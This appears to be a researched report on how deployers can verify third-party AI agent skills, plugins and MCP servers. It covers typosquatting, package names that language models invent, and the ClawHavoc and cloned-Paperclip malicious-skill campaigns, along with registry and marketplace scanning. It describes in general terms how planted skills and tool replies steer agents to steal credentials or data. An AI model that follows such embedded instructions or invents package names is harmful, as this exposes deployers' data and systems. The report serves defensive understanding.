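# Verifying the Behavior of Third-Party AI Agents, Skills and Tools from Public Registries

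## What a deployer installs and what there is to verify

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works toward a goal over many steps, alternating between reasoning and calling tools such as a web search, a file editor or a company database. A newly installed agent has broad abilities but little information about how a particular office works, so people add packages, which contain written instructions, connections to outside services, or both. Many of these packages come from registries, which are public catalogs where people can find or download them. Some registries also list whole agents. Whoever installs a package is its deployer and bears the consequences of what it does. The deployer has often never met the publisher, the account or organization that put the package in the registry.

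Programmers share code through registries such as npm and PyPI, and the newer registries for agents are mostly modeled on them. According to Nesbitt (2026), who writes about software packaging, a registry of skills may be a hosted marketplace, an indexed hub or simply a list of GitHub repositories. A package can be listed without anyone having reviewed it. Most agents that load skills can also install one directly from a repository address, without going through a registry.

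### An expense-report skill, and the plugin around it

Suppose that a forty-person architecture firm would like its agent to file travel expenses, and that a publisher called Tallybrook offers a skill for the job. (Both are invented.) A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads and follows. In the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic developed and then released as an open standard, the only compulsory file is SKILL.md. It opens with a name and a description and continues with the instructions themselves. Tallybrook's run as follows:

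> Find the receipts for the trip the user names. Note the date, merchant and amount of each. Run the totals script and compare the result with the limits file. Show the user a draft. When the user approves it, submit the report.

The agent loads the skill in stages. At startup it reads only the name and description of each installed skill. When an employee asks for help with the costs of a site visit, the agent matches the request to the skill's description and reads all of SKILL.md into its context, the text the model works from. It then follows the instructions, opening the limits file or running the script when the instructions call for them.

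To submit the report, the agent needs an MCP server that connects it to the firm's expense system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of MCP's development kits above 400 million a month. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol, in this case a single tool named submit_report. The host is the application the deployer runs, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor with an agent inside. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the host controls connections, enforces security policy and handles the user's consent.

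A plugin bundles such parts so that they install together. Until recently each host had its own layout for plugins. On August 6, 2026, a group of maintainers from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format, and Google joined them the same day. Under the Agent Plugins specification a plugin is an ordinary directory with a manifest, a folder of skills and a file that lists MCP servers. Tallybrook's would look like this:

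```
tallybrook-expenses/
├── plugin.json              name, version, author
├── skills/
│   └── expense-report/
│       ├── SKILL.md         the instructions
│       ├── scripts/         the totals script
│       └── references/      the limits file
└── mcp.json                 where to find the submit_report server
```

Agent Plugins 1.0 uses plain directories instead of compressed archives, partly so that people can inspect plugins with everyday tools, which helps a deployer. *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026) calls it "a package format and nothing more." The specification has no install mechanism, no permission model, no verification of where a package came from, and no requirement for a sandbox (an isolated environment in which a program cannot reach real data). Hou and colleagues, who work at Google, defend these omissions on the ground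 that a code editor and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users. That seems fair as a matter of design, but it means that conformance to the specification shows only that a plugin's files are in the right places.

The specification requires hosts to reject any package file whose path leads outside the plugin's own directory. This rule governs how the host finds the plugin's files and, according to the specification, does not sandbox the programs that the plugin starts. Once a server from the package is running on the firm's computer, it can open whatever the operating system allows.

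### How a skill differs from a software library

A software library is code that a programmer's own program calls. Even if the code is buggy or malicious, its text largely determines what the computer will do, and a patient reader can in principle work that out. Tallybrook's first instruction, "Find the receipts for the trip," determines much less because it names no folder. One model might look in the user's downloads and another might search the mailbox, and a model upgrade could change where the agent looks even if no file in the package has changed. Agent Skills' *Specification* allows such ambiguity because it places no restrictions on how the body of SKILL.md is written. Willison (2025), a software developer who read the specification when it came out, liked how tiny it was but also called it "quite heavily under-specified."

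The instructions also have a wider effect than a library function does. As Nesbitt points out, a skill's text joins the instructions that steer the agent and stays in context after the skill has finished, so it can affect later decisions in the same session, including how the agent uses other skills. The skill's description is in context even before the skill is used. The model reads Tallybrook's description of its skill at every request, even if nobody at the firm has filed an expense since March.

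The effect of the same five lines also depends on the host's permissions. In a host that can read one folder and has no network access, the agent drafts a report but can't complete the last step. If the host can access the mailbox, the sentence about receipts may lead the agent to search private correspondence. If the user has approved all tool calls in advance, "when the user approves it" is only a request to the model, unless the host itself blocks submit_report until a person clicks to approve it.

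Hosts differ in this way. By default, the code editor Zed asks the user to allow or deny an installed skill when the agent invokes it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every component of a plugin inherits all the user's permissions and nothing runs in a sandbox, according to an August 2026 security guide from the software company Red Hat. The skill format has an optional field, allowed-tools, in which a publisher lists tools the skill may use. Nesbitt reports that some hosts enforce the field, some treat it as advice, and others do not read it.

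It would be natural to take allowed-tools for a limit on the skill, but the format defines it as a list of pre-approved tools, which is closer to a waiver. A real limit looks more like the condition that Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, write down:

A(x, g) = 1 only if T_s ⊆ T_permitted(x)

Here x is the agent's current state, g is its goal, and A equals 1 when the skill activates. T_s is the set of tools the skill declares, and T_permitted(x) is the set that the current situation permits. If the expense skill declares a file reader, the totals script and submit_report, and the firm has not permitted submit_report, the skill should not start. A host should check this condition, but it covers only declared tools, so the host also has to apply the same limit at each call.

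Badhe and colleagues rate skills as partly verifiable before use, and tools and fixed workflows as verifiable. Their rating for tools rests on the schema, the formal description of what a call must contain. This makes tools verifiable only in a narrow sense, because a schema for submit_report shows that the tool expects an amount and a date, but not what the server does with them. Their rating for skills looks right. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. They trace the most severe threats to the structure of the skill format, particularly the missing boundary between data and instructions and the single approval that then persists, and conclude that incremental fixes alone will not remove these threats. They analyze the design and do not report how often harm occurs.

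### Four questions

"Can this package be trusted?" runs together several questions that call for different evidence:

- Who published this?
- Are these the files they published?
- What will it do?
- Is that acceptable here?

Evidence about the publisher comes from outside the package. It can be control of a registry account, web domain or source repository, or a signature that someone has linked to a verified identity. If the firm confirms that this is the same Tallybrook it has dealt with before, it knows whom to call when something breaks, but it has not yet learned anything about the totals script.

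Of the four questions, whether the files are the published ones has the clearest answers, and they come from cryptography. A program can compute a hash, a short fingerprint, from a file's contents. The common function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same contents always give the same hash, and cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly produce a second file to match. If someone raises the hotel limit in Tallybrook's limits file from 150 to 1,500, the hash of that file changes entirely. For a whole folder, a program can hash each file and then hash the list of results. Comparing hashes shows only whether two sets of files are identical, and the comparison is only as good as the source of the reference hash, since an intruder who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it. Ordinary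 package managers record hashes at installation so that a later download must match. Nesbitt finds that the equivalent records for skills typically hold a name and a version number but no hash of the contents, even where the registry has already computed one. Pinning, which fixes an installation to one exact version, depends on recording those hashes.

A digital signature connects a hash to the holder of a key. The publisher generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and gives out the public one. Signing software uses the private key and the package's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the package. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these contents. Identifying the signer takes separate evidence linking the key to a name, and a thief with a stolen key can also produce valid signatures.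 Sigstore, a signing system founded at Red Hat, reduces the danger of theft by replacing the long-lived key with short-lived certificates bound to an identity, and it records each signature in a public log. Projects can sign their official release and distribute derived copies elsewhere. For example, the official release of Apache Magpie, an Apache Software Foundation project, is a signed source archive, and its entries in agent marketplaces are a convenience derived from that release.

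None of this shows what the package will do. To find out, a deployer can read the files, run a scanner (an automated tool that inspects a package and returns a verdict), try the package in a sandbox with made-up receipts, or rely on signed results from somebody else's tests. Each of these gives only partial evidence, for the same reasons that a skill differs from a library. The publisher's own description is weaker evidence still. MCP lets a server label its tools, for example as read-only or destructive, but a server can apply the read-only label to a tool that deletes files, according to a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. Under the protocol, every such label is therefore a hint, which hosts must distrust unless it comes from a server they already trust. So the firm can rely on the label on submit_report only about as much as it already trusts Tallybrook.

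No publisher, registry or tester can certify that the behavior is acceptable, because that depends on facts about the deployer. The firm knows whether its receipts show clients' names and whether its contracts allow those names to be shared outside the firm. It also knows what else is installed, which matters because an agent becomes open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The Model Context Protocol post makes this point using Willison's term for the combination, the "lethal trifecta". An expense skill that reads the mailbox brings in both private data and messages written by outsiders. Evidence about the skill alone cannot show whether the session also has a way to send data out, because that depends on the other tools in it.

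Good answers to some of the questions do not guarantee good answers to the others. Tallybrook might be a reputable company whose signed, unaltered skill does exactly what its description says. If that includes sending every receipt to a server abroad, the firm might still have to refuse it. Conversely, an anonymous publisher's skill might consist of twenty lines of advice on sorting receipts, with no scripts. A careful reader can review it in two minutes, and the author's name hardly matters if the host has no network access and the skill can't reach anything confidential.

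### Packages on disk and services behind an address

For many packages, unlike those discussed so far, the files are not available to examine. The Model Context Protocol documentation calls the program an "MCP server" wherever it runs, and gives a local and a remote example. The local one is a file-access server that the host launches on the user's own machine, and the remote one is the server of the error-tracking company Sentry, which runs on Sentry's platform. In an Agent Plugins package, a local server's entry gives a command to run, while a remote server's entry gives a web address and perhaps some fixed headers. If Tallybrook runs submit_report on its own computers, the firm can inspect the address but not the program behind it.

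This leaves the firm with no files to compare, so one of the four questions no longer applies. A hash of mcp.json stays valid even if Tallybrook rewrites everything behind the address, and as Red Hat notes, a change in what a remote server returns requires no new commit to the plugin's repository and so is not reviewed there. The firm can still partly answer the question of identity, because the plugin format requires an encrypted HTTPS connection for any server not on the user's own machine, and HTTPS gives good evidence that the traffic reaches whoever controls that domain. The firm can also test the service, but the results show only how it behaved that day. A remotely hosted agent is even harder to verify, because its operator can swap the underlying model as well as the code, and the deployer sees only requests and replies.

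The division is not clean, because a downloaded package seldom contains everything it uses, and a hash of its folder doesn't cover the rest. Its server entry may name a program that the host looks up elsewhere on the machine. Its skill may install more software from several ordinary registries, or fetch a document from the web each time it runs. Nesbitt notes that whoever controls that document can then influence the agent's instructions. The plugin format also gives each plugin with a local server a writable data directory, separate from the package, which survives updates and may hold installed dependencies and generated code.

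A local server is not necessarily safer, either. The firm can read its code, but the code runs on the firm's machine, often with the user's own rights. A remote server cannot open the firm's files by itself. The Model Context Protocol is designed so that a server receives only the context it needs while the full conversation stays with the host, so a firm that sends Tallybrook only dates, merchants and amounts limits what Tallybrook can learn. Limiting what the server sends back is harder, because its replies go into the agent's context, where the model may treat text in them as instructions.

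## Checking that the package and its publisher are the ones you meant

Before the architecture firm can decide whether to trust Tallybrook, it must be sure that the package on the screen is Tallybrook's. Package managers, the programs that fetch and install packages, accept whatever name the user types, and on an open registry a stranger can publish under almost any name that is still free. Choosing a name easily mistaken for that of a trusted package is called typosquatting. It has been a problem on programmers' registries for about ten years, and most measurements of it come from them.

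### Misspelled and rearranged names

In the classic experiment, done for a bachelor's thesis, Nikolai Tschacher of the University of Hamburg uploaded packages under 214 look-alike names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems (the Ruby registry) between November 2015 and January 2016. An algorithm generated 166 of the names from possible typos of two package names, and Tschacher chose the rest by guessing how people misspell. The packages were harmless. When installed, each one sent basic facts about the computer to a university server and printed a notice that the user had probably installed the wrong package.

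Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code* reports that 17,289 computers ran the packages 45,334 times, and that about half of the confirmed installations had administrator rights. Edge (2016), in *Typosquatting in package repositories*, puts the administrator share at 43% and counts 15,221 addresses for PyPI, 1,631 for RubyGems and 525 for npm. Roughly a tenth of the addresses that Tschacher could trace to a hostname belonged to Amazon's cloud service, so some installations probably came from scripts that contained a typo. Very few people followed the link in the notice.

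At the time, Tschacher found no malicious packages of this kind, only several that other people had uploaded as warnings. Malicious look-alikes did appear later, and LWN reported on a study of 40 that PyPI had removed. Eighteen had misspelled names, like urlib3 for urllib3, and 24 had confusable names, like nmap-python for python-nmap (two were both). Typing carefully does not protect against names like nmap-python, because they contain no typo.

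Such names take almost no effort to register. Veracode's *a pypi typosquatting campaign post mortem* lists three variants of one package name that an attacker registered within six seconds in February 2023. A single name can also mislead many people. The blogger tweedge reports in *typosquatting nltk on pypi* that a harmless package called ntlk was installed 28,839 times from 10,938 addresses in about seven months, until PyPI's maintainers removed it under their ban on typosquats.

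Tschacher suggested that registries block likely typos in advance, search their server logs for names that users often get wrong, and stop packages from running code during installation. Edge objected that a ban on installation code only postpones the harm, because a program that later imports the wrong package will run its code anyway. The objection is stronger for skills, because an agent reads a skill's instructions whether or not any code ran during installation.

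Package names are also confusing in registries that carry MCP servers, because publishers often add a prefix or suffix to mark a package as an MCP server but don't agree on which one. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in these additions. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Most of these maintainers may well be honest, since two developers can easily write a server for the same service. But if the firm finds tallybrook-mcp next to tallybrook-mcp-server, it can't tell from the names which one, if either, Tallybrook published.

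### Names that language models invent

Users can get a package's name wrong without making the mistake themselves. In *typosquatting in package managers* (2025), Nesbitt traces wrong names to typing errors, tutorials that users copy from, and language models that recommend packages that don't exist. Anyone can then register an invented name and wait for users to install the package, which security researchers call slopsquatting.

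*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) was the first large measurement of how often language models invent package names. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, collected the names of the packages the code needed, mostly by asking the same models, and checked those names against lists of everything on PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million package references, 19.7% were to packages that did not exist, and these included 205,474 distinct invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. These figures are lower bounds, because an invented name that somebody had already registered counted as real.

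How often models invent package names matters less to an attacker than whether they repeat the same ones. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%, so an attacker could predict a large share of these names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five newer models, released between October 2025 and March 2026, and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of their package mentions were invented. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model among the five, did about as well as the commercial ones. The commercial models show no clear improvement since 2024, but the comparison is loose because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements instead of asking the models for a list. All five models now have successors,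 and the study did not cover agents that look packages up before answering.

Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models. The rate fell to 11.5% when the system first retrieved reference material for the model.

Churilov checked 2,282 of the invented names against the live registries in November 2026 and found that 25, about 1%, had become real packages within roughly six months. At least one of these carried malware. All five models had invented the same 104 names, which makes those the most useful to an attacker, and a list of them had been publicly accessible by accident since April. Churilov detected no extra registrations as a result, but the samples were so small that only a jump to about 10% would have shown up. The models also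 suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware. On this evidence, slopsquatting does happen, but attackers have so far exploited only a small share of the available names.

Checking that a suggested package exists offers no protection once an attacker has registered the name, as Spracklen and colleagues point out. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports on 385 runs of coding models on local machines, in which a classifier flagged 179 of 823 suggested packages as invented. Half of the flagged names were already on PyPI, so an existence check alone would have accepted them. Not all of those packages are malicious (one of them, taskgraph, is a Mozilla project).

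Models invent names for skills too. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same invented skill name in all ten runs of a prompt in 53% of the cases tested, and that 219 of the names were each invented independently by at least two models. Skills can also spread an invented name further than a chat answer could. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes an npm package name, react-codeshift, that a language model had made up. By January 2026 the name was in 237 GitHub repositories because people had copied, forked and translated skill files without checking them. Eriksen registered the name with an empty package before anyone else did, and the package began to get downloads, some from agents following their instructions.

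If somebody at the architecture firm asks the agent to "install the Tallybrook expense skill", the agent may supply a name from memory, which could be wrong even if nobody at the firm mistyped anything. A person should get the exact name from Tallybrook and give it to the agent.

### ClawHavoc and the cloned Paperclip skills

Two campaigns in 2026 show how this happens in skill registries. The earlier one was on ClawHub, the main marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the end of January. Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills, 12% of the marketplace, and attributes 335 of them to a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and the researcher Oren Yomtov confirmed each finding. By February 16,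 ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones.

Other counts differ. By February 5, the security firm Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, including 677 to a single account, according to Li and colleagues. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analyzed in the platform's first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks. The firms looked at different skills at different times, so the exact share is uncertain, but none of these estimates is small.

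Only 29 of the skills in Koi's audit imitated ClawHub's own name. Most of the rest offered some ordinary function under a plausible name, often with a few random characters at the end. A filter for misspellings of ClawHub would have caught fewer than one in ten. Checking how many skills each publisher has listed looks more useful, since anybody who opens the profile of the account with 677 skills will notice the number, though a deployer who looks only at a single listing won't see it.

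The later campaign depended much more on mistaken identity. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes it day by day. On July 2, 2026, an attacker registered a web domain and a GitHub organization with names close to those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's source code, including its skills. By July 5 the copied skills, still identical to the originals, had appeared on skills.sh, a public registry run by Vercel. On July 11 the attacker altered them, and that same day they ranked eighth on the registry's list of trending skills.

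Zenity Labs found the skills late on August 1, when the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family. That total covers many skills, several of which shared a repository and referred to one another, and Zenity Labs stresses that it does not know how many people were affected. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of the report. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that anyone who had already installed a copy still has to delete it by hand. It also notes that Zenity sells security products for agents, which is a reason for some caution about how the company frames the threat but little reason to doubt the dates.

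The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI in July. Outside researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the altered skills stayed up for about three weeks. PyPI had not checked the attacker's identity any better than skills.sh had. The packages seem to have been caught sooner because several parties routinely examine new uploads to PyPI, while in July hardly anyone was doing the same for skills.

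### What each identity check proves

A namespace is the part of a package's full name that belongs to its publisher, such as "tallybrook" in tallybrook/expense-report. Only the owner can publish inside it. Boggiano (2016), in *Typo Squatting and Packagist*, quotes Tschacher's praise for this arrangement, which Packagist, the main PHP registry, already used. If a user gets the package name wrong but the publisher's name right, an attacker cannot have published a package under the mistaken name. For example, four of the 104 model-invented names on Churilov's list fall inside an npm namespace that an organization owns, so outsiders cannot register them.

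The weak point is then the publisher's name. A registry can make the name more reliable by tying the namespace to a web domain or a code-hosting account and asking the publisher to prove control of it, for example by placing a code in the domain's settings or by signing in. This is good evidence that one party controls both the namespace and the domain, but it does not show that the domain belongs to the company the deployer has in mind. In the Paperclip case, the attacker owned both the look-alike domain and the look-alike organization, and would have passed either test. Somebody still has to know the right domain and compare it letter by letter with the publisher's.

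The best way to find a vendor's official listing is to follow a link from the vendor's own site. If Tallybrook's website links to a listing, whoever controls the website endorses that listing, and the deployer doesn't have to judge between similar names. A link from the listing to the website proves nothing, because an attacker can link to the real site or build a false one. A package's description of itself as official is no better. The deployer also has to reach the right site, preferably through an invoice or an earlier contract rather than a search result or a model's suggestion. Even then, the link normally identifies a listing rather than a particular version, so it stays in place when the files behind the listing change. Many skills have no vendor link because an enthusiast wrote them for somebody else's product.

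A marketplace could also verify the business behind an account by checking company records and confirming that the applicant can act for the company. Li and colleagues wrote in April that no skill marketplace tied publication to a verified identity, so the case for doing it rests more on reasoning than on results, but the reasoning is fairly good. On ClawHub, a publisher needed only an account more than a week old, and an attacker who lost one could open another for free. If each account required a real company, Antiy's twelve accounts would have required twelve companies, or at least twelve convincing forgeries, and would have left a paper trail. The deployer would also get a legal name to put in a contract or a complaint.

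But verification confirms only that a business exists. Company names are not unique across countries, so a genuine Tallybrook Ltd. may have nothing to do with the Tallybrook the firm knows. The check also excludes hobbyists, even though a hobbyist's twenty-line skill may be good.

An account's age and history are easy to look up and filter out the crudest attempts, but they are weak evidence. Had skills.sh required a GitHub organization to be at least a week old, the Paperclip clones would have appeared on July 9 instead of July 5, still two days before the attacker altered them. The good record the clones built up before then reflected the Paperclip developers' work. Longer waiting periods would help more, although attackers can wait too. Zenity (2026) reports finding hundreds of look-alike package names that somebody had reserved and left empty, and these are gaining age while they sit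 unused. Zenity also describes another malicious skill that went undetected for several months and climbed into the top 150 of a popular registry, by which time its age would have counted in its favor.

An old account is valuable as evidence if it has a long record of work that other people have used and examined, under a name with a reputation to lose. A deployer can check for this by looking at the publisher's other packages, who contributes to them, and how the publisher has handled reported faults. This takes longer than checking the account's age. It still only provides evidence about the past, and gives little protection if a thief takes over the account.

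All four checks concern who the publisher is, but a publisher whose identity is certain can still publish a harmful package. One of the two malicious PyPI packages in the Paperclip campaign was published through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm an account's identity to another. The package did come from the GitHub repository it was linked to, but that repository belonged to the attacker. Honest publishers can also cause harm, through a careless instruction or a dependency they never looked at. A publisher's identity also stays the same when the files change. A deployer who checked which GitHub organization owned the cloned Paperclip skills on July 10, and again on July 12, would have got the same correct answer both times.

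## What marketplaces check before they list a package

To keep out harmful packages, a marketplace has to examine the publisher as well as the files or the service behind them. Some marketplaces scan every version and have people try out some of the tools, while the official registry for MCP servers examines no code. The rules change quickly (ClawHub changed its set of scanners at least twice between July and November 2026), so any description of them holds only for the date it was written.

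### The official MCP Registry

The official MCP Registry, whose backers include Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft, is a central list of publicly available MCP servers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the registry was still in preview as of May 31, 2026, and its maintainers might reset its data before the general release.

The registry stores a short file about each server, not the server's code. The file contains the server's name, a description, instructions for starting it and a pointer to either a package on a registry such as npm or PyPI or the web address of a remote server. Names come from a web domain written backwards, such as com.tallybrook/expenses, or from a GitHub account, and a publisher must prove control of the domain or account before using it. This stops strangers from publishing under com.tallybrook, but they can still register a look-alike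 domain and publish under that.

According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the maintainers leave security scanning to the package registries that hold the code and to the marketplaces that copy entries from the list. A package on npm still gets whatever scanning npm does. A remote server has no package registry, so if Tallybrook lists only a web address, the first security check is left to the marketplace that copies the entry, which may not do one.

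The Model Context Protocol maintainers remove a listed server only for illegal content, malware, spam or a complete failure to work. They leave up servers that are buggy or have security vulnerabilities. In their moderation policy, they advise users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation" because a community project has little capacity for it. When they remove a server, its entry stays readable with the status "deleted", and each marketplace that copied the entry has to notice the change and act on it.

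This is mostly a division of labor, because the maintainers built the registry to supply other marketplaces and do not intend agents to read it directly. But a buyer could easily mistake "listed in the official MCP Registry" on a vendor's website for an endorsement, when the listing shows only that the publisher controls a name. Each version's entry is permanent, but for a remote server it fixes only the address.

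### ClawHub's scanners and its AI judge

ClawHub, the marketplace that ClawHavoc hit, publishes far more about its scanning than Anthropic or OpenAI do. In February 2026 OpenClaw, the project that runs it, began sending new skills to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. Each skill was already public while the scan ran. ClawHub then approved skills rated benign, added a warning label to suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones.

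Antivirus engines mostly recognize known malware, but a skill can do harm without containing any. OpenClaw gives the example of a skill that claims to summarize a user's logs while a bundled script sends them to someone else. OpenClaw first tried to catch such cases with its own AI reviewer, then in mid-2026 announced a fuller design with NVIDIA.

In that design, each new version of a skill goes through VirusTotal, a static analysis that searches the text for dangerous code patterns, and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that combines fixed rules with a language model's reading of the skill. SkillSpector looks for hidden instructions, excessive capabilities and mismatches between what a skill claims to do and what it does. A language-model agent called ClawScan then acts as a judge. It reviews the scanners' results and the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history, then labels the skill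 clean, suspicious or malicious. A SkillSpector finding cannot block a skill by itself. OpenClaw defends the use of a judge by pointing out that no two scanners agreed on more than about a tenth of the skills that either one flagged.

OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), an open-source release of the pipeline from July, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge. ClawScan lets a deployer run much the same checks on a skill from any source, so the architecture firm could scan Tallybrook's folder itself even if Tallybrook had never published on ClawHub.

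ClawHub has changed its scanners since the announcement. By September 21 it had added A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, and used VirusTotal only as background evidence, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*. By November 25 that page no longer mentioned VirusTotal and listed SkillSpector, A.I.G and ClawScan's own risk analysis. OpenClaw gives no reason there for the change. The current version of A.I.G cannot inspect one kind of compiled file, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains such files until Tencent releases a fix.

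ClawHub now also keeps a new release out of search results and downloads until its checks finish, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing* (also as of November 25). It does not publish the release if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out.

Users see an audit status and a risk level for each release. "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk, "Review" means the user should read the findings before installing, "Warn" means there is a high-impact concern, and "Malicious" means nobody should install the release. The risk level measures how much the release could affect when used as intended. ClawScan does not count powerful capabilities against a release if the publisher discloses them and they fit the stated purpose. OpenClaw's example is a publishing skill that gets "Review" with medium risk because it can act through the user's account. Tallybrook's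 skill would probably get a similar result even if it did exactly what its publisher said. Only malicious content or an unfinished check keeps a release out of the marketplace, so users can still install one marked "Warn".

ClawScan reads a skill without running it, according to *Skill Publish* (2026), ClawHub's May audit of a skill with that name. "Pass" therefore means that a language model read the files and found nothing seriously inconsistent with the description. For the expense skill, a pass would be decent evidence about the totals script but much weaker evidence about where an agent will look when it follows the instruction "Find the receipts."

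The published findings are often more useful than the status. OpenClaw's *Truclaw* (2026), the audit of a plugin that makes an agent wait for a person's approval, warns that the plugin sends sensitive details of tool calls to outside services without fully disclosing this. In November, a dependency check by the security company Endor also found 15 known vulnerabilities reachable from the plugin's code. A deployer can investigate each of these findings. OpenClaw's *Pinclaw* (2026), the audit of another plugin, reports no confirmed suspicious behavior, but adds that the auditor could not read the files and that users should treat the review as incomplete. SkillSpector ran on neither plugin because neither contained any skills.

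ClawHub checks identity less thoroughly than content. The first part of a plugin's name must match the account that publishes it, and publishers cannot tag skills with words such as "official" or "verified". OpenClaw's instructions do not ask publishers to prove their legal names. People get involved mainly when something goes wrong. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, users can report a listing, and moderators can hide it while they investigate.

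### Anthropic's plugin directory

Anthropic's directory supplies plugins to the Claude apps and Claude Code. As of December 1, 2026, a publisher submits a plugin from a GitHub repository, and Anthropic confirms with GitHub that the publisher's account can change that repository. The repository may be private during review but must be public before the listing goes live, which lets deployers read the source. Publishers also answer questions about whether the plugin handles personal data, where it sends the data and how long it keeps them. Anthropic does not explain in its instructions how, or whether, it verifies the answers.

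Anthropic then scans each version for security problems and compliance with the directory's rules. A version can pass, fail or be held for review by an Anthropic employee, who must clear it before it can go live. Anthropic's published pre-submission checklist for developers lists the findings that send a version to a reviewer. If a version fails the security scan, the publisher may see a category for the problem, such as sending data to an undisclosed destination.

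A version that passes still has to be published. By default, the publisher requests publication of each version and an Anthropic reviewer publishes it. Anthropic can relax this so that a reviewer publishes only the first version and later ones go live automatically once they pass. Or it can let the publisher release the first version too, after a reviewer has approved the plugin.

Under the default setting, a reviewer publishes each version that passes the scan, but Anthropic does not say whether the reviewer reads it first. It specifies a reading only for versions that the scan holds back. The setting appears in the publisher's portal, and the instructions do not indicate that users can see it. If the architecture firm knows only that a version of Tallybrook's plugin is in the directory, it can infer that the version passed an automated scan or that a reviewer cleared it, but not that a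 person read it.

An "Anthropic Verified" badge gives somewhat more assurance. Anthropic explained in February that plugins with the badge have had additional review, while others get a basic automated review. That explanation was still on the site in June.

The directory's rules cover more than malware. Under the Software Directory Policy, Anthropic also forbids hidden or encoded instructions, descriptions that do not match what a tool does, and packages that tell Claude to fetch instructions about its behavior from elsewhere. The last rule matters because someone could change those outside instructions after the package is scanned. Anthropic publishes no detection rates in these documents, so readers can't tell from them how reliably the scan catches violations.

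None of this protects someone who installs a Claude Code plugin from outside the directory. Red Hat warns maintainers of such plugins that without platform guardrails, users depend entirely on the maintainer's discipline.

### Community and Verified connectors

Tallybrook's plugin would need two submissions to Anthropic. If a plugin uses a remote MCP server that its publisher runs, the publisher must submit that server separately as a connector, and connectors go through a different review. As of November 23, 2026, Anthropic automatically scans new connectors for compliance with its policies and lists them as "Community" by default. Anthropic may later choose a connector for "Verified" review, which is slower and includes a reviewer's functional test of each tool.

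An automatic process chooses which connectors to review for the Verified label, based on how useful they seem to be for Claude's users. Publishers do not need to apply. This is a sensible way to ration reviewers' time, but usefulness is a poor guide to risk. A new expense server with forty users could remain a Community connector indefinitely, even though it receives receipts with clients' names on them. The lack of a Verified label therefore does not mean that a connector failed a review.

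The Verified and Community labels have the same written criteria. Claude runs a connector's tools the same way under either label, so it doesn't restrict Community connectors' tools more tightly. The only difference Anthropic mentions is that a connector must be Verified to show embedded websites.

The functional test matters most for checking the labels on individual tools. Publishers must mark each tool as read-only or destructive where either applies. Claude can run read-only tools without asking the user each time, but it always asks before running a destructive one. If Tallybrook marked submit_report as read-only, Claude might submit reports without asking. A reviewer who calls the tool and sees a report appear in the test account has a good chance of noticing the error. For a Community connector, the automatic scan would have to catch it. Anthropic may test some Community connectors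 too, since it requires test credentials from all publishers and rejects tools that return unexplained errors, but it promises to test every tool only for Verified connectors.

### What Anthropic's skill scanning leaves out

Anthropic's Enterprise plan also includes a scan for skills and plugins that an organization's own members upload, which Anthropic documents separately from the directory's scan. Since October 2, 2026, it has been on by default for organizations that had not already chosen a setting. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, Claude reads the uploaded files and returns "pass", "warn" or "fail", usually within two minutes. Members can use a package with a warning after they acknowledge the warning. A failed package stays blocked unless someone with the right permission allows it.

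The scan does not cover MCP servers, skills that reach users through a connected server, skills that people create with Claude, or packages that the organization already had when it turned scanning on. Organizations that manage their own encryption keys, have Anthropic retain no data, or use the configuration for US health-privacy law get no scan. Many of them probably chose these arrangements because their data are sensitive, so some of the deployers with the most to lose have to do this check themselves.

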